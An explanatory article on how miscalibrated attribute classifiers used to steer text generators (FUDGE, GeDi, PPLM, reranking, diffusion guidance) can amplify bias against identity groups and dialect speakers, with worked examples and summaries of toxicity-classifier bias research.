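# Bias from miscalibrated classifiers in steered text generation, and how calibration and auditing can reduce it

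## How a classifier steers a text generator, and what calibrated scores are

Classifier guidance controls what a language model writes without changing the model. A second model, the attribute classifier, scores text for a property such as toxicity, politeness or helpfulness, usually as a probability. A decoding program then shifts the language model's output toward text with the desired scores. Developers have used the technique to make generated text less abusive, keep it on topic and make translations more formal.

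The classifier's mistakes carry over to the generator. If a toxicity classifier gives harmless sentences about gay people a moderate toxicity score, a generator steered away from toxicity will produce fewer of those sentences, even though the developer didn't intend that. The size of the effect depends on how wrong the scores are for each group of people and on how strongly the developer steers the generator.

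### Writing one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities (the bar reads "given"):

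P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Developers can partly control how the next token is drawn even without a classifier. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the common settings: always take the most probable token, draw only from the top few, or adjust a "temperature" that makes the distribution flatter or sharper. These settings make text more varied or more predictable, but they don't measure whether it is insulting.

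A developer could fine-tune the generator to steer it, but for a model with tens of billions of parameters this takes a lot of computing, as Wang and colleagues point out. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, note that a fine-tuned model picks up features of its fine-tuning data besides the desired attribute, and that each new attribute may need its own round of training. A separate classifier avoids most of these problems. It needs only the generator's output probabilities, so a developer can swap in a bigger generator later, provided the new generator splits text into the same tokens. A developer can also combine several classifiers, say one for formality and one for topic, by adding the logarithms of their scores, if the attributes are roughly independent.

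A cruder option is to generate many texts and discard those without the desired property. This is sound in principle, but if one text in a thousand has the property, the developer has to generate about a thousand drafts for each usable text.

### From Bayes' theorem to an exponent

Let a stand for the attribute, for instance "not toxic". The developer wants texts drawn from P(x | a), the generator's distribution restricted to texts that have the attribute. Bayes' theorem gives

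P(x | a) = P(x) × P(a | x) / P(a)

The denominator P(a) is the share of all the generator's output that has the attribute. It is the same number for every text, so it only rescales the result, and the rule reduces to a proportion:

P(x | a) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)

The generator supplies P(x), the probability of text x. The classifier's score estimates P(a | x), the probability that text x has attribute a. Multiplying the two and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the steered distribution.

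The same step works for a single token. The steered probability of a next token is proportional to the generator's probability for it, times the classifier's score for the text with that token added. The classifier's task is harder here because it must score an unfinished text for a property of the finished one. Yang and Klein trained their classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, and their results show some ability to anticipate later text. When steered toward the topic of space, their generator produced "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list of space words, and the phrase led to "Earth", which was on the list.

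Scores for unfinished text can also be misleading. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) found that their detoxified generator sometimes stopped mid-sentence. They attribute this to the classifier, which could not score a text as safely non-toxic until the text had ended, so ending early was the surest way to get a good score. They worked around this with a hand-set constant that shifted the classifier toward "non-toxic" from the start.

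Most systems add one more piece, an exponent w on the classifier's score s(x):

P_w(x) ∝ P(x) × s(x)^w

This exponent is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the classifier has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule again. For larger whole numbers, the effect is the same as having w independent raters each approve a text with probability s(x), and keeping only the texts that all of them approve. With five raters, a text that scores 0.9 is kept 59% of the time, and a text that scores 0.6 is kept 8% of the time.

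Developers raise the strength above 1 because 1 often looks too weak, although Bayes' theorem gives no reason to do so. The practice has a well-known origin in image generation. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reports that at a strength of 1, the classifier gave the generated images about a 50% probability of being the requested object, but they did not look like it to a human eye. Raising the strength fixed that and pushed the classifier's probabilities close to 100%, but it also made the images less varied. In one test, recall, a measure of how much of the real range of images the generator covers, fell from 0.65 at strength 1 to 0.44 at strength 10.

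Exponents can be even larger in text generation. Krause and colleagues used 30 in their experiments, though this isn't directly comparable with exponents in other systems because theirs acts on a score already adjusted for the length of the text. Yang and Klein considered a strength setting but left it out because it "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". They are right about the mathematics. With an exponent above 1, the output no longer follows the generator's own distribution restricted to texts with the attribute, but leans toward whatever the classifier scores highest.

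Suppose a developer is steering a text generator toward "not toxic", the text so far is "My new neighbor is", and there are only three candidates for the next token, each a single word. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next word | Generator's probability | Classifier's score | Steered, w = 1 | Steered, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 50% | 0.9 | 65.2% | 92.5% |
| gay | 30% | 0.6 | 26.1% | 7.3% |
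| awful | 20% | 0.3 | 8.7% | 0.2% |

At w = 1 the products are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.69, gives the fourth column. At w = 5 the scores shrink to about 0.590, 0.078 and 0.002 before the multiplication, and "friendly" ends up with nearly all of the probability.

Steering lowers the probability of "awful", as intended. But "My new neighbor is gay" is no more toxic than "My new neighbor is friendly", so suppose its correct score was also 0.9. With that score, "gay" would have had a probability of 34.6% at w = 1 and 37.5% at w = 5, both higher than before steering, because the probability taken from "awful" goes to the other two words. The same scoring error therefore removes about a quarter of the probability "gay" should have had at w = 1, and about four fifths at w = 5.

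*Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026), which applies the same formula to sequences that describe chemical reactions, gives a condition for when steering reverses the order of two tokens. To lift one token above another to which the generator gives a higher probability, the ratio of their classifier scores, raised to the power w, has to exceed the ratio of the generator's probabilities. In the table, the generator's probabilities for "friendly" and "gay" are in the ratio 5 to 3. At w = 1, a classifier would have to score "gay" 67% higher than "friendly" to reverse that order, but at w = 5, 11% higher would be enough. This is why strong steering works even with a so-so classifier, and why small differences between scores, real or mistaken, start to determine what the generator writes.

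### What a calibrated score means

Whether 0.6 was a wrong score is hard to settle from one sentence, which is either toxic or not. It takes a collection. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the attribute turns up: among texts scored 0.8 for toxicity, about 80% are toxic, among texts scored 0.3, about 30%, and so on for every score. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, a paper from Meta on repairing scores, write the condition as

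P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

where f(X) is the score and Y = 1 means that the text has the attribute.

Calibration differs from accuracy. If 8% of a set of comments are toxic, a classifier that scores every comment 0.08 is perfectly calibrated but useless for steering, because it gives every text the same score. Calibration is also a property of averages, so a classifier can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for some groups of texts. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 texts 0.8 for toxicity, and 800 of them are toxic. Of the 1,000, 900 mention no social identity, and 750 of those (83%) are toxic. The other 100 mention gay people, and 50 of those (50%) are toxic. The score is 30 percentage points too high for the texts that mention gay people and about 3 points too low for the rest, and these errors cancel in the overall average.

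Real classifiers show this pattern. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on 160,000 online news comments and tested it on 20,000 more. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between scores and observed rates, was 0.013 over the whole test set, which is very good, and 0.010 on comments that named no identity. Across the eight identity groups, it ranged from 0.039 for comments that mention women to 0.144 for comments that mention Jewish people.

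Some of that spread is probably noise. Only 83 test comments fell in the Jewish group, and because ECE averages absolute gaps, random scatter in a small sample counts as error. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it, because the groups for women and men had more than 500 comments each and still had around four times the ECE of comments with no identity. For comments that mention white people, the plain error rate was also about 20 percentage points higher than for comments that named no one. So a score of 0.85 from this classifier doesn't mean the same thing for a comment that mentions, say, Muslims as it does for most comments. A steering formula multiplies by the score without correcting for this difference.

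A "group" here is any set of texts or users that share a social trait, such as texts that mention an identity or texts written in a particular dialect. A comment about Black women belongs to at least three overlapping groups: comments about Black people, comments about women, and comments about Black women. A classifier can be calibrated for the first two and still be miscalibrated for the third. Multicalibration is the stricter property of being calibrated within every one of many groups, which may overlap.

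### When steering makes a bias larger

A generator can produce unequal text simply because it learned from unequal text. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) defines bias amplification as a model making the biases in its training data worse, and stresses that the data alone doesn't explain this effect. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of training images with a keyboard showed a man, but an image-labelling model predicted a man in 83% of the images where it predicted a keyboard.

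Part of the cause was that the model predicted men more often than they appeared across all images (75.6% against 71.2%). Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cut-off for turning scores into predictions, without retraining it, so that the two rates matched. The overall amplification, by the measure then in use, fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

Amplification is the difference between two gaps. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated grading of students who are still learning English, calculates the gap in high-score rates between those students and others in the model's predictions, then subtracts the same gap in the human-labelled data. A positive result means the model widened the gap. Zero means only that the model copied it, so a zero result doesn't mean the gap is acceptable. For example, a model that reproduced a 70% male share of keyboard users would score zero even if that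 share was undesirable.

Steering adds a second possible baseline, the same generator without steering. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the total bias of image generators into two parts. Model bias is the distance between the generator at some reference guidance strength and a target, which may be the training data or an even split. Guidance bias is the change that results from moving the strength away from that reference. Suppose 10% of stories should have a gay character, but the unsteered generator includes one in 8% and the steered generator in 5%. The model accounts for 2 points of the 5-point shortfall, and guidance accounts for the other 3. The steered output looks better or worse depending on the baseline, so a claim of amplification needs to name one.

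For text, the unsteered generator is usually the more practical choice. Few people outside a company can count who appears in its training data, but anyone who runs the steered system can set w to 0 and count again. The split also matters for correcting bias, because Kim and colleagues found that image generators others had debiased at one strength moved away from their target when a user picked a different strength.

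### Three kinds of unequal output

Steering can change how often a generator writes about a group, what it says about that group, and how well it serves people who write in the group's dialect. One of these can change without the others, and fixing one can make another worse.

The first is measured by group share, the fraction of generated texts that belong to a group. The neighbor example shows a group's share collapsing on a small scale. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists the extreme form, erasure, among the harms of generative systems, alongside stereotyping and demeaning a group. A toxicity score does not detect erasure, because leaving gay people out of a text does not make it toxic.

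How a text portrays people is harder to measure. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) use "regard", the social impression a text gives of the people it mentions. Regard differs from tone. For example, a sentence saying that a man known for his kindness died alone has a sad tone but positive regard for him. When the researchers asked DialoGPT, a chatbot model of the time, what Shanice was known for, it generated "Fighting people?" For Molly, it generated a description of a great writer and comedian. They chose that pair by hand, but their wider analysis found that the model tended to write more negatively about people with popular Black names. This kind of harm can also occur in polite text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how later training can make a model's portrayal of a group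 one-dimensional. A toxicity classifier may give a polite stereotype a high score for "not toxic".

Dialect bias can affect the people who use a system, whoever the text is about. Much of the research compares African American English (AAE) with Standard American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had language models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, on 12 traits. Such ratings measure a model's impression of a writer but don't show that the writer gets worse help. In steering, however, the scores affect the output, so a classifier that overestimates the toxicity of AAE will push a generator away from continuing in it, even in a conversation about the weather. Counting identity words would miss this bias because the text need not mention anyone's race.

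## Where the classifier's score enters the generator

A classifier's score can enter the generation process at different points, and the entry point can affect which of the classifier's errors reach the text. Developers can use the score to rank finished drafts, adjust the probability of each next token, or change the generator's internal state. Researchers developed most of these designs between 2019 and 2022, and newer methods still build on them.

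### Scoring finished drafts

In the simplest design, the classifier scores complete drafts from an unmodified generator, and a program decides which ones to keep. Keeping each draft x with probability s(x) produces exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule at w = 1.

A filter usually has a fixed threshold instead, say 0.7:

kept drafts ∝ P(x) if s(x) ≥ 0.7, otherwise 0

Here the size of an error matters less than whether it moves the score across the threshold. The sentence about a gay neighbor should score 0.9 for "not toxic" but gets 0.6. This error has no effect if the threshold is 0.5, but it removes the sentence from the output if the threshold is 0.7.

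Reranking draws several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. (Developers who do this with a reward model call it best-of-N sampling.) If R(x) is the share of the generator's output that scores below x, the chance of getting x from r drafts is roughly

r × P(x) × R(x)^(r−1)

With ten drafts, a text at the top of the ranking becomes ten times as likely as before, and a text in the middle becomes about 50 times less likely. This formula depends only on the text's rank, not on the value of its score. Squaring every correct score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.6 becomes 0.36, would therefore lead to the same choice of drafts. So would any other monotone distortion, meaning a change to the scores that keeps their order.

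This only protects against errors that are the same for every text. If a classifier lowers scores from 0.9 to 0.6 only for texts that mention gay people, those texts rank below other texts that score 0.7, and reranking picks them less often.

Reranking is also limited by what the generator writes. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, had people judge texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with and without reranking. Reranking raised the share of texts on a requested topic only from 11.1% to 15.8%, but raised the share with a requested sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%. GPT-2 writes negative sentences fairly often without any steering, so the candidates usually included one.

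### Scoring every candidate token

FUDGE, the method of Yang and Klein, steers while the text is still growing. It applies Bayes' rule to each next token, but to save computing it considers only the generator's 200 most probable tokens:

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × s(text so far + next token)

The formula uses the classifier's score as a probability, so the score's value matters as well as its rank. A token outside the top 200, such as a rare dialect spelling, can't appear whatever its score.

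This kind of steering can produce texts that the generator would almost never write on its own. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and asked for a second line that had the right meter and rhyme and ended a sentence. GPT-2 alone never produced such a line, so reranking a handful of drafts would not have helped. With FUDGE, it did so 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check 45% of the time, which reflects the limits of the check more than the quality of the poetry.

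### Consistent scores for unfinished text

Multiplying by a score at every token doesn't automatically give the right distribution over whole texts. It does if the scores are consistent, which means that each score equals the average of the possible next scores, weighted by the generator's probabilities:

s(x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = Σᵥ P(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × s(x₁…xᵢ₋₁v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If an unfinished sentence scores 0.7 and has two equally likely next tokens, their scores could be 0.9 and 0.5, but not 0.9 and 0.7. Correct scores always meet this condition, because the chance that a text will turn out non-toxic is the average of the chances one token later. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to meet it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans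 and colleagues, 2024) derives the same condition for scores of any kind.

The proof that this is enough is short. To make the steered probabilities sum to 1, the program divides them by a number Zᵢ, which is exactly the sum on the right-hand side above. If the scores are consistent, Zᵢ equals the previous score, so the steered probability q of each token is

q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × s(x₁…xᵢ) / s(x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

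When these are multiplied together over a whole text, every score in between appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels. That leaves

q(x) = P(x) × s(x) / s(empty text)

Consistency implies that the score of the empty text is the average score of all finished texts. If the finished texts have correct scores, this average is P(a), and the formula is Bayes' theorem. FUDGE at w = 1 then samples exactly from P(x | a), apart from the cut-off at 200 tokens.

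Consistent scores can still be wrong. If a classifier gives finished sentences about gay people 0.6 instead of 0.9, and its scores for unfinished sentences agree with that, the output contains the error once, at its original size. Inconsistent scores add errors of their own, because Zᵢ no longer equals the previous score and a factor r is left over at every token:

q(x) = P(x) × s(x) / s(empty text) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where rᵢ = s(x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / Zᵢ

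Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.6 to the unfinished sentence "My new neighbor is gay", but the score returns to the correct 0.9 as soon as the sentence continues harmlessly. The leftover factor is still 0.6 / 0.9, so the generator writes the finished sentence only two thirds as often as it should, compared with the sentence about a friendly neighbor.

Such a factor can apply to a dialect at every token. If a text in AAE scores 0.6 at every step, while the average score across possible continuations is 0.612 because some switch to Standard American English and score higher, the factor is 0.98 per token. Over 50 tokens, it multiplies to 0.36.

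Meng and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the ideal and the actual output, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If every score is within a factor of 1.1 of the correct one (roughly 10%), the bound is 9.7 for a text of 50 tokens. If the scores are also consistent, the bound is 0.19 at any length. These are worst cases, and typical errors may partly cancel.

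Consistency depends on the generator as well as the classifier, because the average uses the generator's probabilities. Switching to a bigger generator, one of the attractions of a separate classifier, can therefore make consistent scores inconsistent even if the score of every finished text is still right. For this reason, Meng and colleagues train their classifier on the generator's own output and criticize FUDGE for relying on outside data. But that criticism doesn't apply to all of Yang and Klein's experiments, because they trained the couplet classifiers on ten million texts from GPT-2.

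Zhao and colleagues correct the error during generation. Their program writes many texts in parallel and, for each one, divides Zᵢ by the previous score, which gives the inverse of the error factor. It then copies partial texts with high values and drops those with low values. With enough parallel texts, the output approaches P(x) × s(x) even if the scores for unfinished texts are poor, but the scores for finished texts still have to be right.

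An exponent w above 1 breaks the guarantee even when every score is correct, because raising scores to the power w before averaging them gives a different result from averaging them first. For example, suppose an unfinished text scores 0.5 because half of its next tokens lead to a score of 0.9 and half to 0.1. At w = 5, its own score raised to the fifth power is 0.031, but the average of the next scores, each raised to the fifth power, is 0.295. Completions of this text therefore get about a tenth of the weight that P(x) × s(x)⁵ would give them.

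### A small language model as the classifier

FUDGE's classifier has to score every candidate token separately. GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, gets the scores for the whole vocabulary at once. Its classifier is a small language model trained on texts that each start with a label, such as toxic or non-toxic. The small model reads the text so far twice, once after each label, and each reading gives a probability for every possible next token. Bayes' theorem turns the two sets of probabilities into scores. With c for the desired label and c̄ for the other one, the score of a text of t tokens is

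s(x₁…xₜ) = P(c) × P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(c) × P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) × P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

This score then enters the steering formula with the exponent w. Krause and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 without steering.

Comparing the small model's probabilities under the two labels cancels the effect of features that are about equally common under both. When Krause and colleagues trained the small model on movie reviews and let it write by itself, more than half of its positive texts resembled movie reviews. When it steered GPT-2 instead, 2% of the positive texts did. But if the toxic training texts contain more African American English than the non-toxic ones, the dialect does not cancel and itself counts as evidence of toxicity.

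The formula Krause and colleagues used in GeDi differs from Bayes' theorem only in raising each P(x₁…xₜ | label) to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a constant they fitted on complete labeled texts. They found that this worked better for texts of varying length, but it rescales the scores. Suppose α is 20, both labels are equally likely at the start, and every token is 1.2 times as probable under "non-toxic" as under "toxic". Bayes' theorem gives a score of 71% after 5 tokens, 97.5% after 20, and over 99.99% after 80. GeDi's formula gives 97.5% at all three lengths.

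The rescaled formula isn't necessarily worse than the unmodified one, which tends to become too certain if the small model's errors accumulate in one direction. But fitting α on complete texts doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.8 after five tokens means an 80% probability. Rescaling preserves the order of candidates for the same position, so it wouldn't affect a ranking, but GeDi applies an exponent and then a threshold instead of ranking.

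When applying the threshold, the program keeps every token that scores above 0.8. It also keeps enough of the highest-scoring tokens to hold at least 20% of the steered probability, and sets the rest to zero. In the neighbor example, the program would remove "gay", with its mistaken score of 0.6, at any guidance strength.

An exponent and a threshold respond differently to the same change, as shown by the constant that Krause and colleagues added to stop detoxified texts from ending early. If the constant for "toxic" stayed at zero, the addition raised the classifier's prior probability that a text is non-toxic from 50% to 88%. This raised all the scores, so they also had to raise the threshold, from 0.8 to 0.97. On the old scale, 0.97 is about 0.81, so the filter hardly changed.

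Two tokens that had scored 0.8 and 0.5 now scored 0.967 and 0.881. At an exponent of 30, this reduced the first token's advantage over the second from a factor of more than a million to about 17, although their order stayed the same.

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) deliberately rescale the scores. They noticed that text loses fluency when the guidance strength passes a critical value, because words that express the attribute score much higher than ordinary ones. In their example, a generator continues "The painting" with a positive tone. "Good" scores 0.909 and "of" scores 0.375, so strong steering produces "The painting good". They replace each probability p from the class-conditional models with −1/ln p, which changes the scores to 0.667 and 0.46. At a guidance strength of w = 5, this cuts the advantage of "good" over "of" from a factor of 84 to about 6.

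With scores this compressed, Air-Decoding could use an exponent of 140 and still produce readable text. In the paper's sentiment tests, 96.8% of Air-Decoding's texts had the requested sentiment, with a perplexity of 27, compared with 94.2% and a perplexity of 170 for GeDi. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and fluent text usually has a low value. The two systems' small models were also trained differently, so rescaling may not explain the whole gap.

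Like GeDi, DExperts, which Wang and colleagues class as contrastive decoding, compares a model of desirable text with a model of undesirable text. But it adds the difference between their outputs directly to the generator's output, without first turning it into a probability. A probability can't go above 1, so GeDi treats two tokens that both score close to 1 almost the same. DExperts has no such ceiling, so a token that is much rarer in toxic text keeps its full advantage over one that is only somewhat rarer.

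### Changing the generator's hidden states

PPLM, the method in Dathathri and colleagues' paper, is the oldest of these and works quite differently. As a language model reads, it stores a large set of numbers for each token, called hidden states, and uses them to predict the next token. PPLM changes these numbers, written H, before the model generates each new token.

First the classifier computes a score from the hidden states. The program then calculates the gradient of the score's logarithm, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would raise it fastest. It moves the hidden states a short way in that direction and repeats this, usually three to ten times:

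ΔH ← ΔH + α × ∇ log s(H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log s(H + ΔH)‖^γ

ΔH is the total change so far, α sets the step size, and γ controls how much PPLM evens out differences in gradient size. The generator then makes its prediction from the changed states. Without limits, these changes soon produce nonsense that scores well, so PPLM also penalizes predictions that stray too far from the original ones and mixes the original ones back in.

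PPLM can use a very small classifier. For sentiment it was a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, and for topics it was a list of words. PPLM raised the share of texts on topic to 46.9%, compared with 15.8% for reranking, and combining the two gave 51.7%. However, Krause and colleagues found that PPLM took about 3.1 seconds per token, more than 30 times as long as GeDi.

Dathathri and colleagues also steered GPT-2 away from toxicity. The share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6% with prompts designed to provoke racist output. With ordinary one-word prompts, it fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks", an increase small enough to be due to chance.

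Calibration concerns the value of a classifier's score, but PPLM uses the score's slope, so calibration guarantees very little for this design. A perfectly calibrated classifier's score can still change sharply in response to an identity word, in which case the gradient points away from that word. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group wouldn't fix this, because a correction that preserves the order of scores within a group leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged.

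The table shows what would happen in each design if a classifier returned the square of every correct score.

| Design | What it uses | Effect of squaring every score |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | rank | none |
| Filtering | threshold | fewer drafts pass, unless the developer squares the threshold too |
| FUDGE | probability | same as raising w from 1 to 2 |
| GeDi | probability with an exponent, then a threshold | doubles the exponent and tightens the filter |
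| PPLM | gradient | same direction, possibly longer steps |

A developer can undo this error by changing one setting. But if an error lowers the scores of a single group, no common exponent or threshold can correct it without also changing the treatment of the other groups. Such an error can affect the output of all five designs.

### Strength that changes from token to token

More recent work keeps the formulas but varies the strength. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, start from the observation that some words leave little room for choice. Grammar nearly dictates the next word after "depends", for instance, and pushing on it only damages the sentence. Their program therefore calculates the entropy of the generator's predictions at every token, a measure of uncertainty that is low when one candidate dominates. It does the same for the classifier's scores, and gives each of the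 two a weight:

weight = 1 + 1 / (1 + entropy)

The generator's probability and the classifier's score each have their own weight, used as an exponent. Each weight is 2 when there is no uncertainty and falls toward 1 as uncertainty grows. The classifier's weight is then multiplied by a strength the developer chooses.

Shin and colleagues tuned the systems to produce equally grammatical replies, then compared how often the replies had the requested emotion. Varying the steering strength raised FUDGE's rate from 77% to 81%. With a different steering method and a much larger generator, Llama 2, the rate rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%.

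Low entropy means the scores clearly favor one candidate, which may be the wrong one. If a classifier's bias makes one word stand out, the formula gives that bias more weight. Shin and colleagues also note that steering for several attributes at once is hard to balance when the classifiers differ in scale and calibration, because an overconfident classifier can outweigh the others.

### Guidance in diffusion language models

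All these methods assume a generator that writes from left to right, which a diffusion language model does not do. The most common version starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at a time over repeated passes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes openly available models with up to 100 billion parameters.

A developer can steer these models with a separate classifier, using the same product of probability and score, but the classifier has to score text full of gaps. When a model fills many blanks at once, an exact calculation would have to add up every possible combination of words. Existing methods avoid this by treating the blanks as independent. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) argues that this ignores the connections between words that give a sentence its meaning. These methods may then score an identity word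 separately from its harmless context.

The standard alternative is classifier-free guidance. The same network makes each prediction twice, once with the desired attribute in its input and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

log q(x) = log P(x) + w × [log P(x | a) − log P(x)] + constant

By Bayes' theorem, the part in square brackets equals log P(a | x) minus a constant. The difference between the two predictions is therefore an implicit classifier, and w is still the exponent on its probability.

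Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, make this hidden classifier visible by adding up the differences as the text fills in. This gives a running estimate of the probability that the text will have the attribute. In sentences about beverages, with "wine" as the attribute, they could see which words made the estimate jump. An auditor could use the same method to see whether identity words change a hidden toxicity score. The estimate is exact when the true probabilities are known, but in practice Koulischer and colleagues adjust it with a multiplier and an offset, so it needs a calibration check like any other score.

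Koulischer and colleagues also use the estimate to avoid an attribute. If p is the current estimated probability that the text will have the unwanted attribute, the strength of the push away from it is p / (1 − p). The push is weak when p is low but rises steeply as p approaches 1. It is 9 at p = 0.90 and 19 at p = 0.95, so overestimating a probability of 0.90 by five percentage points would more than double the push. They tested this on handwritten digits and antibody sequences, which don't involve social groups.

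Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, trained a second, much smaller network to set the guidance strength at each stage as LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, filled in the text. The smaller network chose among 13 strengths, equivalent to w between 1 and 4, and its reward depended only on the finished text. When the task was to shorten sentences to a given length, the success rate rose from 76.0% with the best fixed strength to 92.8%, and the text became more fluent.

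The best schedule depended on the task. For length, guidance strength peaked in the first half of the process, while for sentiment it started high and fell. In the sentiment task, a separately trained classifier assessed whether the text had the right tone, and its output was also an input to the small network. The classifier's errors could therefore influence the schedule, even though the guidance itself was classifier-free.

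## Why classifiers score some groups wrongly, and how the error is measured

The score of 0.6 for "My new neighbor is gay" was made up, but real toxicity classifiers have made the same mistake. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that such classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Errors like this can come from the comments in the training data or from the people who label those comments, and training can make the errors larger.

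### Identity words in toxic comments

People often aim abusive comments at minorities, so words for those minorities are unusually common in toxic comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 10% of comments were toxic, so nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. The same calculation gives nearly half for "queer", about a fifth for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". A classifier trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, because the data contained too few harmless uses of the word for it to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

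To test whether the imbalance was the cause, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented words to the training data. They tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by filling templates with different identity terms. The differences in false positive rates between terms shrank by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead increased the differences by 5%. Imbalance was therefore a cause, but more than two thirds of the differences remained.

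A high average score for comments containing "gay" can be correct. A classifier that gave each of these comments a score of 0.58 would be calibrated for those discussion pages, where about 58% of such comments are toxic. But the same score would be far too high for a generator's stories if most of them use the word harmlessly. A classifier is calibrated only for a particular collection of texts, and one that steers a generator has to score texts from a new source.

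Much of the later research uses Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that the company behind the Civil Comments platform released them after the platform closed in 2017, and that about ten people rated each one. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues labeled the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the comments. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, but the share is 14% for comments that mention women, 15% for men, 21% for transgender people and 28% for gay people.

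Borkan and colleagues used these comments to test two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. Both versions tended to score harmless comments as more toxic if they mentioned an identity, especially Black, gay or Jewish. Jigsaw had trained the later version with extra harmless examples, most of them short. That version did better than the earlier one on short comments but hardly better on comments in general. It did not improve even on short comments if they mentioned Black or Asian people, whom the extra examples did not cover.

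Even a calibrated classifier can give higher scores to harmless comments about one group. Suppose a classifier can detect only whether a comment mentions gay people. It would score all such comments 0.28, including the harmless ones, and everything else a little under 0.08. Both scores would match the observed rates. Higher scores for harmless comments put a group at a disadvantage, but checking whether the scores are miscalibrated requires comparing them with observed rates.

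### Raters who misread a dialect

The observed rates depend on human judgment, which can be biased. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two sets of labeled tweets often used to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model based on word use and US census data. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more often raters had labeled it "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

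Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set. The classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). Raters had labeled most of the AAE tweets in this set offensive, so a classifier could label nearly all the AAE tweets correctly while mislabeling almost half of the non-offensive ones.

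These numbers don't show whether the raters were wrong or the AAE tweets in these sets really were more offensive. To find out, Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the tweet said that it could offend someone in 42.5% of their judgments of AAE tweets. The figure was 33.1% for raters who also saw the dialect and 30.1% for those who also saw the author's race.

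The instructions also told raters in the second and third groups that some words are usually harmless in AAE. Part of the drop may therefore come from raters following the instructions, or from not wanting to seem prejudiced. About 75% of the raters were white, so the results may not show how speakers of the dialect would judge the tweets. Still, the same words got different labels depending on what raters knew about the writer, and a text classifier usually doesn't have that information. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary AAE way of saying the same thing, a score of 95%.

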